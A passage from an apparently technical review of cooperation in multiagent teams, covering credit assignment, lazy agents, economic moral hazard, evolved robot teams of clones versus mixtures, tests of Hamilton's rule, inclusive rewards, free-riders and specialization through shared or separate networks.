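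*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated a similar problem with two simulated rovers and two targets. The first rover could reach either target, but the second could reach only the target closer to the first rover. When each rover received a mixture of the team reward and a bonus for being close to a target, the first rover learned to take its teammate's only target. With the team reward alone, the rovers learned nothing useful because they succeeded too rarely. Khadka and colleagues solved the task by training individual skills on the bonus and evolving whole teams on the team reward.

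Potential-based shaping is a safer way to add bonuses. It assigns a score to every state of the environment, gives a bonus when the score rises and takes it back when the score falls. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues note that this provably leaves the game's Nash equilibria unchanged, although designing the scores requires knowledge of the task.

### Lazy agents and shirkers

The term "lazy agent" comes from Sunehag and colleagues, who found that a single controller trained to run two agents sometimes left one of them inactive. They use the example of a soccer team whose players share a reward for goals. If one player becomes the better scorer, the other's shots lead to worse results on average. The weaker player therefore learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice it needs to improve. Later researchers have also reported lazy behavior in teams of language models.

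Sharing weights can help because an inactive agent then learns from its teammate's successes. In a task where two agents had to carry objects through one narrow corridor, training them with VDN and separate weights produced lazy agents. With shared weights and role labels, they learned the task perfectly.

Economists study a similar-looking problem with a different cause. In Holmstrom (1982), *Moral Hazard in Teams*, members cannot observe one another's effort. Member *i* receives a payment *s*ᵢ(*x*) that depends only on the team's output *x*, and bears the cost *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) of its own effort *a*ᵢ. If the payments always add up to exactly *x*, no payment rule makes the best effort levels an equilibrium.

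For example, suppose two people's output is the sum of their efforts, and effort *a* costs each of them *a*²/2. Together they do best if each chooses an effort of 1, which leaves a surplus of 1 after costs. If they split the output equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of effort produces, so each chooses an effort of 0.5 and the surplus falls to 0.75.

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof that no other division would work. At the best effort levels, a member who shirks enough to reduce output by a small amount saves about the same amount in effort. To deter this, the shirker's pay must fall by at least that much. Nobody knows who shirked, so everyone's pay must fall by that amount. In a team of *n*, total pay would have to drop by *n* times the lost output, but it can drop only by the lost output.

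The team can solve the problem by sometimes giving up money. In the example, each person could receive 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If one chooses an effort of 1, the other's best response is also 1, because it earns 0.9 at a cost of 0.5. But if one does nothing, the other would need an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 0.9, so both doing nothing is also an equilibrium. Holmstrom saw administering such schemes as a reason for firms to have an owner who is separate from the workers. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, later showed that such schemes do not always work when workers are risk-averse.

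A training program does not have Holmstrom's budget problem, because it can credit every team member with the whole result instead of dividing it. Effort also doesn't reduce a member's own reward unless an engineer adds a penalty, for example by subtracting each robot's energy use from its reward. Unlike a shirker, who gains by letting others work, a lazy agent receives the same reward as its teammates and would receive more if it learned to contribute.

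### Do credit problems reveal conflict?

A single agent can have a credit assignment problem, so finding one in a team doesn't show that the team consists of separate agents with competing interests. Zhang reports that the model DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average for a problem from a hard mathematics competition. A single reward for the final answer doesn't show which tokens mattered, but that doesn't mean the tokens have competing interests. Conflict can also exist without a credit assignment problem, as when two robots compete for a fixed prize and their contributions are measured perfectly.

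A better argument for the claim is that credit problems make conflict possible. Training only reinforces behavior that came before high rewards; it does not make the common reward each member's goal. When the signal is noisy, habits that slightly reduce the team's reward can survive. A robot might learn to hold on to shelves that a teammate could deliver sooner. Similarly, a slightly harmful gene can spread by chance in a small population of organisms. Evolved robot teams also face a version of the credit problem when selection is based only on the whole team's score.

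Even when difference rewards solve the credit problem, they can give a robot preferences that differ from the team's. Suppose that early in a shift, robot 1 can store spare batteries where every robot can reach them or where only it can. If every robot can reach them, the team later earns 10 with robot 1's help and 8 without it, so robot 1's difference reward is 2. If only robot 1 can reach them, the team earns 9 with its help and 3 without it, so its difference reward is 6. A program that calculates the reward only from the later situation would train robot 1 to make its teammates dependent on it. The guarantee of alignment no longer holds because the subtracted term depends on robot 1's earlier action.

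A credit problem is therefore a reason to look for conflict, but not evidence of it. To find out whether a member has learned to pursue something other than the team's result, researchers need to put it in situations where the two goals lead to different actions.

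## Experiments with robot teams evolved as clones or as mixtures

Experimenters can test the theoretical two-by-two directly with evolved robots, because they can choose independently whether team members are identical and whether selection acts on members or on whole teams. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, ran all four combinations on the same three tasks. Teams of clones did better on both tasks that required cooperation, but conflict within the mixed teams cannot explain the whole difference.

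### Four ways to breed a team

The robots were simulated versions of a real machine about the size of a sugar cube. Ten of them pushed tokens toward a white wall in a square arena 50 centimeters wide. Each robot had a small neural network that turned its sensor readings into wheel speeds, and a string of bits, its genome, encoded the network's 32 weights. The robots did not learn during their lives, so their behavior changed only between generations.

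A clonal team had ten copies of one genome, and a mixed team had ten different genomes. Under individual selection, a robot's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its own score. Under team selection, a team's chance of supplying parents was proportional to its members' total score. The program occasionally recombined the parents' genomes and then mutated the result. For a clonal team, it did this before copying the genome, so every member carried the same mutations.

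Under team selection, the program created each new member of a mixed team by picking two successful teams and taking one random member from each as a parent. All members of a team therefore had the same chance of reproducing, which is repression of competition. But the teams did not reproduce as teams, so robots that had worked well together were separated in the next generation.

The three tasks differed in how much cooperation they required:

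- **Individual foraging.** The arena held six small tokens. One robot could push a small token alone, and only that robot got the point for it.
- **Cooperative foraging.** The arena held four large tokens. Pushing one took at least two robots, and all ten team members got a point for it.
- **Costly cooperation.** The arena held six small and four large tokens, with the same payments.

In the third task, if two robots push a large token to the wall while a third collects a small one, the two pushers get 1 point each, the third robot gets 2, and the team gets 11 in total. Cooperating therefore puts a robot behind teammates that collect small tokens for themselves.

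Waibel and colleagues ran each combination of task and condition 20 times, for 300 generations with 100 teams. In every generation, each team had ten three-minute trials from random starting positions. At the end, they tested the best team from each run another 1,000 times.

### Clones win when the task requires cooperation

In individual foraging, mixed teams under individual selection came close to the maximum score and beat both kinds of clonal team. Mixed teams under team selection did worst. In cooperative foraging, clonal teams beat both kinds of mixed team, and their best scores were up to 70 percent higher. Clonal teams also did better than mixed teams when cooperating lowered a robot's own fitness.

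Among clones, individual and team selection did not produce significantly different results in any task. If four clones score 3, 2, 1 and 0, both kinds of selection give their shared genome a total chance of reproducing proportional to 6, the sum of their scores. Allowing only the top scorers to reproduce could make the results differ by favoring genomes whose copies perform unevenly. Waibel and colleagues tried such a rule, selecting only from the best 30 percent, and still found no difference.

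When cooperation was costly, mixed teams under individual selection collected a larger share of the small tokens than of the large ones, which was a sign of conflict. Teams in the other three conditions collected a larger share of the large tokens. The two kinds of mixed team did not differ significantly in total score, however.

Cooperative foraging involved no such conflict. All ten members of a team always had the same score, so selection could not favor one member over another even when it acted on individuals. The mixed teams still did much worse than the teams of clones.

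### What the control runs ruled out

One possible explanation was the amount of testing. A population of mixed teams contained 1,000 different genomes and a population of clonal teams only 100, but each clonal genome was tested on ten times as many robots. To remove these differences, Waibel and colleagues gave clonal teams one trial per generation instead of ten and cut the mixed population to 100 robots.

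A second possible explanation was credit assignment. When all ten members shared the reward for a large token, a robot that had never touched it gained as much as each of the two that had pushed it. In further runs, the two pushers got 5 points each and the others got nothing, so the team's total was still 10.

| Task | Original runs | Equal testing | Equal testing, only the pushers paid |
|---|---|---|---|
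| Individual foraging | Mixed teams under individual selection ahead of clones | No significant difference between them | Already paid only the collector |
| Cooperative foraging | Clones ahead | Clones ahead | Clones ahead, then mixed teams under individual selection |
| Costly cooperation | Clones ahead | Clones ahead | Clones ahead, then mixed teams under individual selection |

The advantage of mixed teams in individual foraging therefore came from trying more genomes. In the other two tasks, rewarding only the robots that pushed made mixed teams under individual selection perform better than those under team selection, but not as well as the clones. Waibel and colleagues suggest that a member of a mixed team has a harder problem because it must coordinate with nine different partners that change every generation, while a clone only has to coordinate with copies of itself. They did not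 test this explanation separately.

*Evolution of Cooperation in Artificial Ants* (Waibel, 2007), the thesis from which the study grew, reports a further control with the small tokens, which a robot could collect without help. When the scores no longer showed which robot had collected a token, clones beat both kinds of mixed team. Sharing the reward was enough to put the mixed teams at a disadvantage. All the robots in a clonal team have the same genome, so selection has the same effect whichever robot collected the token.

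Another experiment changed who was rewarded for large tokens after 300 generations. Until then, mixed teams under individual selection had evolved in the costly task with only the pushers rewarded for large tokens, and they came to collect a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. After the change, all ten members received one point per large token. By generation 500 the preference had reversed and the teams' scores had fallen significantly. Cooperation did not collapse completely, which Waibel and colleagues attribute to controllers too simple to tell the two kinds of token apart reliably.

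A common reward does not necessarily destroy cooperation. Under team selection, where every point counted for the whole team, mixed teams kept their preference for large tokens. Under individual selection, only the large tokens gave a common reward, while the points for a small token went to the robot that collected it. A robot that left the pushing to others therefore received its share of their points and kept all the points for the small tokens it collected.

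The same pattern appeared in an experiment on signaling. Floreano and Keller, in *Methods for Artificial Evolution of Truly Cooperative Robots*, describe robots that could change color near food or poison, which looked the same from a distance. Signaling which object was food helped the group at the signaler's expense. This signaling evolved among related robots and under team selection, but not among unrelated robots under individual selection.

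Mixed teams may do better if each position on the team has its own breeding population. Rollins and Schrum (2017), in *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity*, evolved three predators this way to catch two fleeing prey on a grid without edges, where chasing alone mostly sends everyone in circles. Although the task was cooperative, rewarding each predator for its own performance worked better than rewarding it for the team's. They argue that the poor results of mixed teams drawn from a single population do not apply here, because separate populations can specialize. They did not test clonal teams, so their result does not show whether clones would have done better.

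### A test of Hamilton's rule

Most animals that help one another are neither clones nor strangers. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, used similar robots to study these intermediate degrees of relatedness. When a robot pushed a food item to the wall, one output of its network determined whether it kept or shared the item. Keeping the item earned the robot a reward of *c*. Sharing it earned the robot nothing but gave its seven group mates a total of *b*, divided equally. Selection acted on individual robots according to their final scores.

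The program set relatedness by mixing clones in different proportions. In a group with seven copies of one genome and one copy of another, two randomly chosen members are identical 75 percent of the time, so relatedness is about 0.75. Groups split 6:1:1 had a relatedness of about 0.5, and groups split 3:3:2 had a relatedness of about 0.25. Other groups consisted entirely of clones or of unrelated robots.

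Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors sharing when relatedness exceeds *c*/*b*, the cost to the sharer divided by the benefit to the others. This threshold is 0.25 if a robot loses 1 point by sharing and gives the others 4. Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness with five cost-benefit ratios and evolved 20 populations for each combination. Each population had 200 groups of eight robots and evolved for 500 generations.

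The rule correctly predicted the direction of change in every combination. Robots came to share most items when relatedness was above the threshold and few when it was below. When relatedness equaled the threshold, the average proportion shared stayed near its starting value of 50 percent, and the populations diverged. A standardized measure of the variation between them was 0.204 at the threshold, compared with 0.018 above it and 0.015 below it.

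This test was demanding in one respect, because derivations of the rule often assume that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently. In one of the two combinations that Waibel and colleagues examined closely, 40 percent of test mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and the effect of 59 percent depended on a second mutation.

The test was easy in another respect, because the costs and benefits were additive. A shared item was worth the same whether or not the recipients shared theirs. Large tokens work differently, since one robot pushing alone achieves nothing and two together earn the team 10 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much relatedness a team would need to cooperate on large tokens.

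Another group's simulations support the effect of relatedness at its two extremes. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots worked in pairs and could not remember the past. They evolved to help often when paired with clones, but rarely helped unrelated partners in any of ten runs. With unrelated partners, they helped even less than they would have by chance if they could not see their partner.

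### When robots must divide the work

The token experiments did not include tasks that reward specialization, where the evidence for clones is less consistent. Researchers compare a "clonal" approach, which builds each team from one genome, with an "aclonal" approach, which builds it from several. In the studies that disagree most directly, engineers wanted a final team of identical robots, and the approaches differed in which partners a controller had while it evolved.

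Quinn (2001), in *A comparison of approaches to the evolution of homogeneous multi-robot teams*, expected clones to be the better choice but found that the aclonal approach did significantly better on a cooperative task. One possible reason is that a controller evolved among different partners has to work with all of them, while a clone only has to work with copies of itself.

Later work on a task in which robots had to take different roles did not reproduce this advantage. Trianni (2012), in *On the Evolution of Homogeneous Multi-robot Teams*, reported that the two approaches did equally well. Tuci and Trianni (2014), in *On the Evolution of Homogeneous Multi-Robot Teams*, found in a longer study of two-robot teams that the clonal approach did better. They concluded that the details of the task, including how the program scores it, matter more than how closely the team members are related.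 The aclonal approach has since done better again in experiments where robots had to redistribute themselves between two jobs, which fits that conclusion better than a general rule favoring either approach.

### What carries over to trained networks

Among present-day teams, those whose members share one network and a common reward most resemble the cloned robots selected as teams, which did well on both cooperative token tasks. A team of language-model specialists resembles them less closely, because its members have different roles and the token tasks gave no advantage to specialization.

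Clones cooperated equally well under individual selection, but this finding does not carry over to networks that learn from individual rewards by following a gradient, because such a network can learn to defect against its own copies.

The experiments may also exaggerate the disadvantage of giving each member its own network. Selection was based only on a score for each robot or team, and the robots got new partners every generation. Four separately trained networks usually keep the same teammates throughout training, and methods such as COMA can estimate what each one contributed. Still, separate networks also did worse when Terry and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents on pursuit and food-collecting tasks.

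The results changed considerably when teams moved from simulation to real robots. Waibel evolved clonal teams of six under team selection for a version of the costly task and transferred the best team from each of 40 runs to physical robots. Their average score fell by 35 percent, and they collected 73 percent fewer small tokens but more than four times as many large ones. Waibel attributes the main difficulty to collisions, which the simulation could not reproduce accurately. Waibel did not transfer mixed teams, so the comparison between clones and mixtures comes only from simulation.

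## Experiments on alignment imposed by a designer and alignment that evolves

Engineers can give a team a common reward from the start, while biological groups had to evolve ways of aligning their members' interests before the groups could have adaptations of their own. This difference in origin does not affect whether the members' interests coincide, but it matters when a team meets a free-rider or its rewards change, because training on a common reward gives the members no practice with either. Recent experiments suggest that engineers can provide some of that practice, but it gives only limited protection.

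### Rewards weighted by genetic similarity

A common reward and purely individual rewards are two ends of a scale. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, designed a reward that also covers everything in between. Each agent has a genotype, a string of artificial genes. The similarity *h* between two agents is the fraction of positions at which their genes match. Agent *i*'s "inclusive reward" is

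*r*\*ᵢ = Σⱼ *h*(*g*ᵢ, *g*ⱼ) *r*ⱼ

where *g*ᵢ is agent *i*'s genotype and *r*ⱼ is agent *j*'s own payoff. The sum includes agent *i* itself, with *h* = 1. If *h* is 1 for every pair, each agent receives the sum of everyone's payoffs, which is the common team reward. If *h* is 0 for every pair of different agents, each receives only its own payoff.

Rosseau and colleagues had such agents play prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by *c* and raises its opponent's by *b*. Cooperating changes the agent's inclusive reward by *hb* − *c*, so it increases that reward whenever *c*/*b* is below *h*. This is Hamilton's rule with similarity in place of relatedness.

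Their first experiment had 64 agents, one for each possible genotype with six genes and two variants per gene. Each agent played against all the others and learned separately how to treat each one. Agents could recognize their opponents but could not see their genotypes or remember their past moves. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity exceeded *c*/*b* and to defect against the rest. If the cost is half the benefit, for example, the rule predicts that an agent will cooperate with the 21 others that share four or five of its genes and defect against the 22 that share two or fewer. Without the inclusive reward, all agents defected.

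In the second experiment, agents could not tell their opponents apart, so each used the same strategy against all of them. They lived in eight communities of eight agents, and each community had its own three-gene genotype. An agent had nine neighbors on average. Rosseau and colleagues varied how many of these came from other communities, to imitate organisms that stay close to where they were born and therefore mostly meet relatives.

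If links within and between communities are equally likely, only one neighbor in nine comes from the agent's own community, and the average similarity is 0.49. If links within communities are ten times as likely, five neighbors in nine come from the agent's own community and the average is 0.75, so cooperating is worthwhile even at a higher cost. Cooperation did increase as the communities became more separate and as the benefit grew relative to the cost. Some agents also cooperated without the inclusive reward, even though defecting always yields a higher reward in that case, so the learners did not always find their best action.

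The match with Hamilton's rule is weaker evidence about evolution than it looks, because the designers wrote the similarity weighting into the reward. Any agent that maximizes *hb* − *c* follows the rule by arithmetic. By contrast, when Waibel, Floreano and Keller tested the rule with evolving robots, relatedness played no part in a robot's score, so sharing could spread only through selection.

Similarity also differs from relatedness. Two genotypes picked at random from the 64 match at three of six positions on average, so *h* averages 0.5. In biology, two random members of a large population have a relatedness of about zero. The inclusive reward therefore weights a random stranger, on average, as much as a full sibling, whose relatedness is 0.5.

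Weighting rewards by similarity does not necessarily create a team either. Rosseau and colleagues imagine agents of type A that share 60 percent of their genes with types B and C, which share only 20 percent with each other. When resources are scarce, A might cooperate with both while B and C fight. The researchers plan to study such cases in a larger world where agents reproduce and mutate. Reproduction and mutation would then determine how closely agents are related, but a designer would still choose how much relatedness affects their rewards.

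### Evolving part of the reward

In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, Wang and colleagues let evolution set the weighting. Each agent learned from its own score plus an internal reward, which a very small reward network computed from all the players' recent scores. They selected the shared reward networks on the group's total score and the action networks on individual scores.

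Groups of five players, drawn from a population of 50, played one of two games. In Cleanup, players score by collecting apples, but apples grow only if someone leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and not at all when none are left. Each player therefore gains by picking quickly, but the group gets fewer apples in the long run. In both games, a player could also give up 1 point to fine another player 50 points.

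| Internal reward | How players were matched | Group's total score |
|---|---|---|
| None | At random | 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators with cooperators | No better |
| A separate network for each player | At random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| A separate network for each player | Cooperators with cooperators | Very high in both |
| One network shared by all players | At random | As high as with matched cooperators |

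The score of 400 in Harvest is what a group gets when everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Members of these groups could fine one another, but that did not prevent the poor result.

When each player had its own reward network and random partners, networks that made their players help others did worse than those that did not, so the networks evolved to be selfish. When all five players in a game shared one network, it could not gain at another network's expense within that game. In Gardner and Grafen's terms, the reward networks did not vary within groups, so selection among them could act only between groups. The reward that produced cooperation evolved, but the researchers had imposed the sharing that allowed it to spread.

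The evolved rewards differed between the games. In Cleanup, an internal reward that rose when other players scored was enough. Harvest seemed to need a more complex rule, perhaps to discourage overpicking. Wang and colleagues see this as a reason to evolve the rewards, since a designer may not know in advance what a game requires. However, a hand-written reward that penalized inequality did just as well in these two games.

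They also point out that their action networks were constantly paired with new reward networks, whereas in biological group selection a cell normally stays in one body. The players also had perfect information about one another's scores, which animals lack.

### How a group can come to align its members

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that a higher-level unit, such as a body or a colony, aligns its members by shaping what they experience. Developing mammals, for instance, produce more cells than they need, and the cells that form suitable connections survive. Such control could also help a group whose members would gain by changing together but not alone, like the robots in the climbing game. If all members receive the same signal and face the same simple choice, they can switch together.

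This kind of control is easier when members are simple, but intelligent members may be more useful. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that members of highly integrated groups tend to become simpler, as in social insects whose specialized castes have smaller brains.

Their account describes what a higher-level unit can do once it exists. In *Design for an Individual*, Watson and colleagues (2022) argue that a theory of evolutionary transitions must also explain where the unit came from, using only selection on the members. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because selection between groups requires cohesive groups, and the traits that make groups cohesive seem to require selection between groups. They think relatedness doesn't solve this problem, because it can explain why relatives who interact cooperate but not how organisms came to interact mainly with relatives.

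One possible answer is "ecological scaffolding". Microbes may form mats around reed stems, so the stems divide them into groups. Some groups die out and others colonize the empty stems, which favors microbes that do well together. The microbes may then evolve traits that hold the group together even without the reeds, but they could also evolve to disperse. Organisms may also evolve traits that affect whom they interact with, such as the number of founders in a new group. In some models, selection favors versions of these traits that increase cooperation.

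Watson and colleagues add their own hypothesis that relationships between organisms might become organized before selection acts on the group, in a similar way to neural networks. Neural networks can become organized through local rules, such as strengthening connections between units that are active together, without any score for the network as a whole. In a two-player model, partners evolved complementary roles, but the model assumed that they were genetically related. Nobody had yet shown the same for larger networks with selection acting only on the members.

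By this standard, neither Rosseau's nor Wang's experiment reproduces a transition, because the designers fixed the weighting in one and the grouping in the other. The common reward in a trained team is like the reed stem, an outside condition that favors cooperation. The parallel with a transition would be closer if the members kept cooperating after engineers removed the reward.

### Exact alignment and tested alignment

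An advantage of imposed alignment is that a common reward aligns the members' scores exactly, which evolution rarely does. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues list cancer, worker reproduction and genes that spread to the detriment of the rest of the genome as conflicts that organisms and colonies have to use resources to police.

Evolved motives can also go out of date. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, explain that evolution slowly aligns an animal's internal rewards with reproductive success, but what leads to success changes as other animals evolve. They therefore gave their simulated agents a fixed reward based on how many copies of their genes survived, which they say is possible only in a simulation.

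Agents share exactly the same reward only while a program computes it and trains them on it. After training, a robot has only the behavior it learned. It never had a teammate that could gain by cheating, so it had no reason to learn to recognize or stop one. Honeybee policing is part of the workers' own behavior and continues without an outside trainer.

But natural selection also tests a group only against the cheats that happen to arise. Abrantes and colleagues simulated a world where families competed for food. They trained some families with reinforcement learning on their gene-based reward and others with an evolutionary algorithm that favored large families. The evolved families learned to sweep across the map in a line, which worked well when no rivals were left. When the researchers put the best families of both kinds in the same world, the evolved ones quickly died out. A history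 of selection therefore helps against rivals only if it included similar ones, and engineers can choose to include them in training.

### Adding a free-rider

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) tested what happens when a cooperative team meets a selfish agent after training. Six agents share a resource over 100 rounds. In each round, every agent either claims the available unit or yields. If one agent claims it, that agent gets all of it. If several claim it, they waste part of it and split the rest. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent that has received the least so far.

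Savcı trained one team to maximize the group's welfare, with extra weight on its worst-off members. Its members all learned to yield, which is fair and wastes nothing as long as all six cooperate. Savcı then froze the team's policy and trained one selfish agent against it, and that agent took everything.

Savcı also trained teams against a growing pool of learned free-riders. The cooperative agents could see how often each of the others had claimed a unit, and they learned to contest a unit when another agent took too much. With no free-rider present, they still wasted almost nothing. A new selfish learner now got only 20 to 25 percent of the resource, compared with a fair share of 17 percent. It mostly held back until the last quarter of the game, when the others had little time left to respond.

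This defense was weaker against an agent that claimed every unit regardless of the response. That agent got 21 percent when contesting a unit wasted 30 percent of it, but 66 percent when contesting wasted 90 percent. At 90 percent waste, a cooperator gains only 5 percent of a unit by contesting it, so it has little reason to continue. The defense also weakened in larger teams. When 24 agents used the policy learned by six, a lone free-rider took almost nine times its fair share at the highest level of waste because the others were slow to detect it. Savcı describes the result as deterring free-riders without making teams immune to them.

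Experiments with pairs of agents support the same conclusion. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), a selfish learner easily exploited an agent that could only cooperate, but learned to cooperate when the agent could respond by defecting. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents learned to cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas when they trained with a mixture of other learners and simple fixed strategies. Without that variety, they had no incentive to learn to identify their opponents.

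### Changing the rewards

Changing the scale of the payoffs can undo cooperation that depends on carefully chosen incentives. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies self-interested agents that reward or penalize one another to encourage cooperation. In its prisoner's dilemma example, one existing scheme needs an incentive of at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten leaves the dilemma the same, but the incentive then has to be at least 10. Another scheme, in which agents learn how large an incentive to give, also lost cooperation after the payoffs changed.

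Altmann and colleagues' own method bases the payments on differences between the agents' rewards. In a single game, a defector and the player it exploits in effect swap payoffs, so cooperating is the better choice at any reward scale.

A common team reward does not have this weakness, because multiplying it by ten leaves the best joint policy unchanged. A new private cost, such as a charge for energy use, is more dangerous because it can misalign the members, just like a badly chosen individual bonus. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) studies two-player games with a shared reward and private costs, and proves that players free-ride less as they become more cautious about what their partner might do.

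Engineers can also make selfish agents share their rewards after training. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a fraction *s* of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With *n* agents, each agent keeps its whole reward when *s* = 1, and all agents receive the same reward when *s* = 1/*n*.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes training selfish agents further with this method. In one case, an agent gave up harvesting apples to clean full time and received a share of what the others picked. In another, seven agents ended up with a fully common reward, which aligned their interests, but they did not learn to coordinate. Together they earned less than one trained agent could earn alone, so they would have done better if one had worked and the other six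 had stayed in an empty corner.

The opposite change, from a common reward to individual payoffs, is closer to removing the reed stem. Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1, their language model trained on company-wide rewards, in games it had not been trained on. In one game, agents chose how much of their money to put into a fund that benefited everyone. Average contributions were 81 percent after 100 training steps, 31 percent after 150, and 50 to 53 percent near the end of training. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout.

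In another game, a risky joint option paid off only if at least six of eight agents chose it, while the alternative gave a smaller but certain payoff. The share of agents choosing the joint option fell from 98 to 56 percent during training. The agents mentioned the safety of the certain payoff more often in their written reasoning, but that reasoning did not become more self-interested.

Zarov and colleagues did not run the same tests on a matching model trained on individual rewards, so the common reward may not have caused these declines. But after many steps of training on a common reward, the agents still did not cooperate reliably once their payoffs were separate. In the game with the common fund, they cooperated reliably only when they could punish one another.

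## Experiments on specialized roles, compared with germ and soma

Members of a team can share a goal and still do better by taking different jobs. Both trained and evolved teams often divide their work this way. A division into germ and soma is much rarer in trained teams, because most training methods let every member's experience change the weights the team keeps using.

### When specialists earn more

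Amir and colleagues study agents that each divide one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner rule turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score for that task, and an outer rule turns the task scores into the team reward. The gain from diversity is the best reward the agents can earn when each may divide its effort differently, minus the best they can earn when all must divide it the same way.

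Suppose two robots have two tasks. In one version, a robot that puts effort *e* into a task adds *e*² to the task's score, so half the effort achieves a quarter as much, perhaps because the robot loses time moving between jobs. In another version, the robot adds √*e*, so half the effort achieves 71 percent as much. The team reward is either the lower of the two task scores or their sum.

| A robot adds | Team reward | Both split their effort evenly | Both do the same task | One robot on each task |
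|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*² | Lower score | 0.5 | 0 | **1** |
| *e*² | Sum of scores | 1 | **2** | **2** |
| √*e* | Lower score | **1.41** | 0 | 1 |
| √*e* | Sum of scores | **2.83** | 2 | 2 |

Specialists do better than identical robots only in the top row, where robots achieve more by concentrating their effort and the team needs both tasks done. If the reward is the sum, two robots that work on the same task do just as well as specialists.

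The general condition uses a property called Schur-convexity. A strictly Schur-convex rule gives a higher result when the same total is spread less evenly, as squaring does, while a Schur-concave rule never does. Amir and colleagues prove that specialists have no advantage if the inner rule is Schur-concave. If the inner rule is strictly Schur-convex and a higher score on any task raises the team reward, specialists do better, except possibly where the only best plans for identical agents put everyone on one task. The top row does not meet the second condition, because raising only the higher score leaves the lower score, and so the team reward, unchanged. Specialists tend to gain most when the outer rule favors even scores across tasks.

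Amir and colleagues tested the theory by training teams with either one shared network or separate networks. Each of the reward's two steps took the minimum, average or maximum, giving nine combinations. In a one-step game with two agents and two tasks, the theory predicts that separate networks gain 0.5 for two combinations and zero for the other seven. The measured gains were 0.504 and 0.496 for those two and within 0.003 of zero for the rest. With four agents and four tasks, the two gains were 0.69 and 0.72, compared with a predicted 0.75.

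They then moved to simulated worlds where agents have to travel. In one, two agents approach two goals. In another, two chasers pursue two escapees among obstacles. In the third, a football drill, one agent has to attack the ball while the other blocks an opponent. The table gives the gain from separate networks. Rewards are on different scales in the three worlds, so the rows can't be compared.

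| World | Best effort on each task, then the lower score | Best effort on each task, then the average | Average at both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Tag | 3.47 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| Football | 1.76 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The theory predicts a gain in the first two columns and none in the third. The 0.36 for tag is weak support, because its standard deviation across training runs was 1.44. In football, the tested rule was only part of the reward, so the theory does not cover that result. An algorithm that adjusted the two rules to maximize the gain also arrived at a convex inner rule and a concave outer rule, as the theory predicts.

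Separate networks can also lower a team's score. When eight agents earned a reward only if they all chose the same task, teams with separate networks scored 0.75 lower on average than teams with a shared network. Separate networks could in principle learn to make the same choice, and Amir and colleagues attribute the lower scores to slower learning.

Agents also do not need separate weights to behave differently. In the world with two goals, agents that shared a network and could not see each other both headed for the midpoint between the goals. With sensors that detected a nearby teammate, they learned to go to different goals. This explains why separate networks lost their advantage as observations became richer.

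### Between one network and many

Several methods are designed to combine the fast learning of full sharing with the variety that separate networks allow. SePS sorts agents into groups early in training and gives each group its own network. SNP removes different nodes of a common network for each agent, and AdaPS combines grouping with this kind of pruning. Kaleidoscope gives each agent a mask that weakens or switches off individual connections.

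Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, propose a method that needs far fewer extra numbers than masks on connections. The weights of a network layer form a matrix, with one number for each connection between an input and an output. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of which responds to one combination of inputs and drives one combination of outputs. These combinations are the singular vectors, and the strength of each pattern is its singular value. In Prism, all agents share the singular vectors and some of the singular values. Each agent has its own mask on the remaining values:

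mask = max(0, *s*/*s*ₘₐₓ − *t*)

Here *s* is the pattern's shared strength, *s*ₘₐₓ is the largest shared strength of any pattern, and *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the agent learns for that pattern. Suppose three patterns have strengths of 2, 1 and 0.5. An agent with a threshold of 0.4 for each gets masks of 0.6, 0.1 and 0, so it uses the patterns at strengths of 1.2, 0.1 and 0 and relies almost entirely on the first. Another agent, with thresholds of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, uses them at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, so it relies mostly on the second pattern.

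The next table shows how many numbers a team of ten would store for one layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs. The figures for Prism and for masks on connections follow Kim and colleagues' formulas.

| Method | What the agents share | What differs between them | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | All weights | Nothing, or a label in the input | 65,536 |
| Three groups | A network within each group | The groups' networks | 196,608 |
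| Masks on connections | One set of weights | How strongly each agent uses each connection | 720,896 |
| Prism | Singular vectors and some singular values | Masks on the other singular values | At most 133,888 |
| Separate networks | Nothing | Everything | 655,360 |

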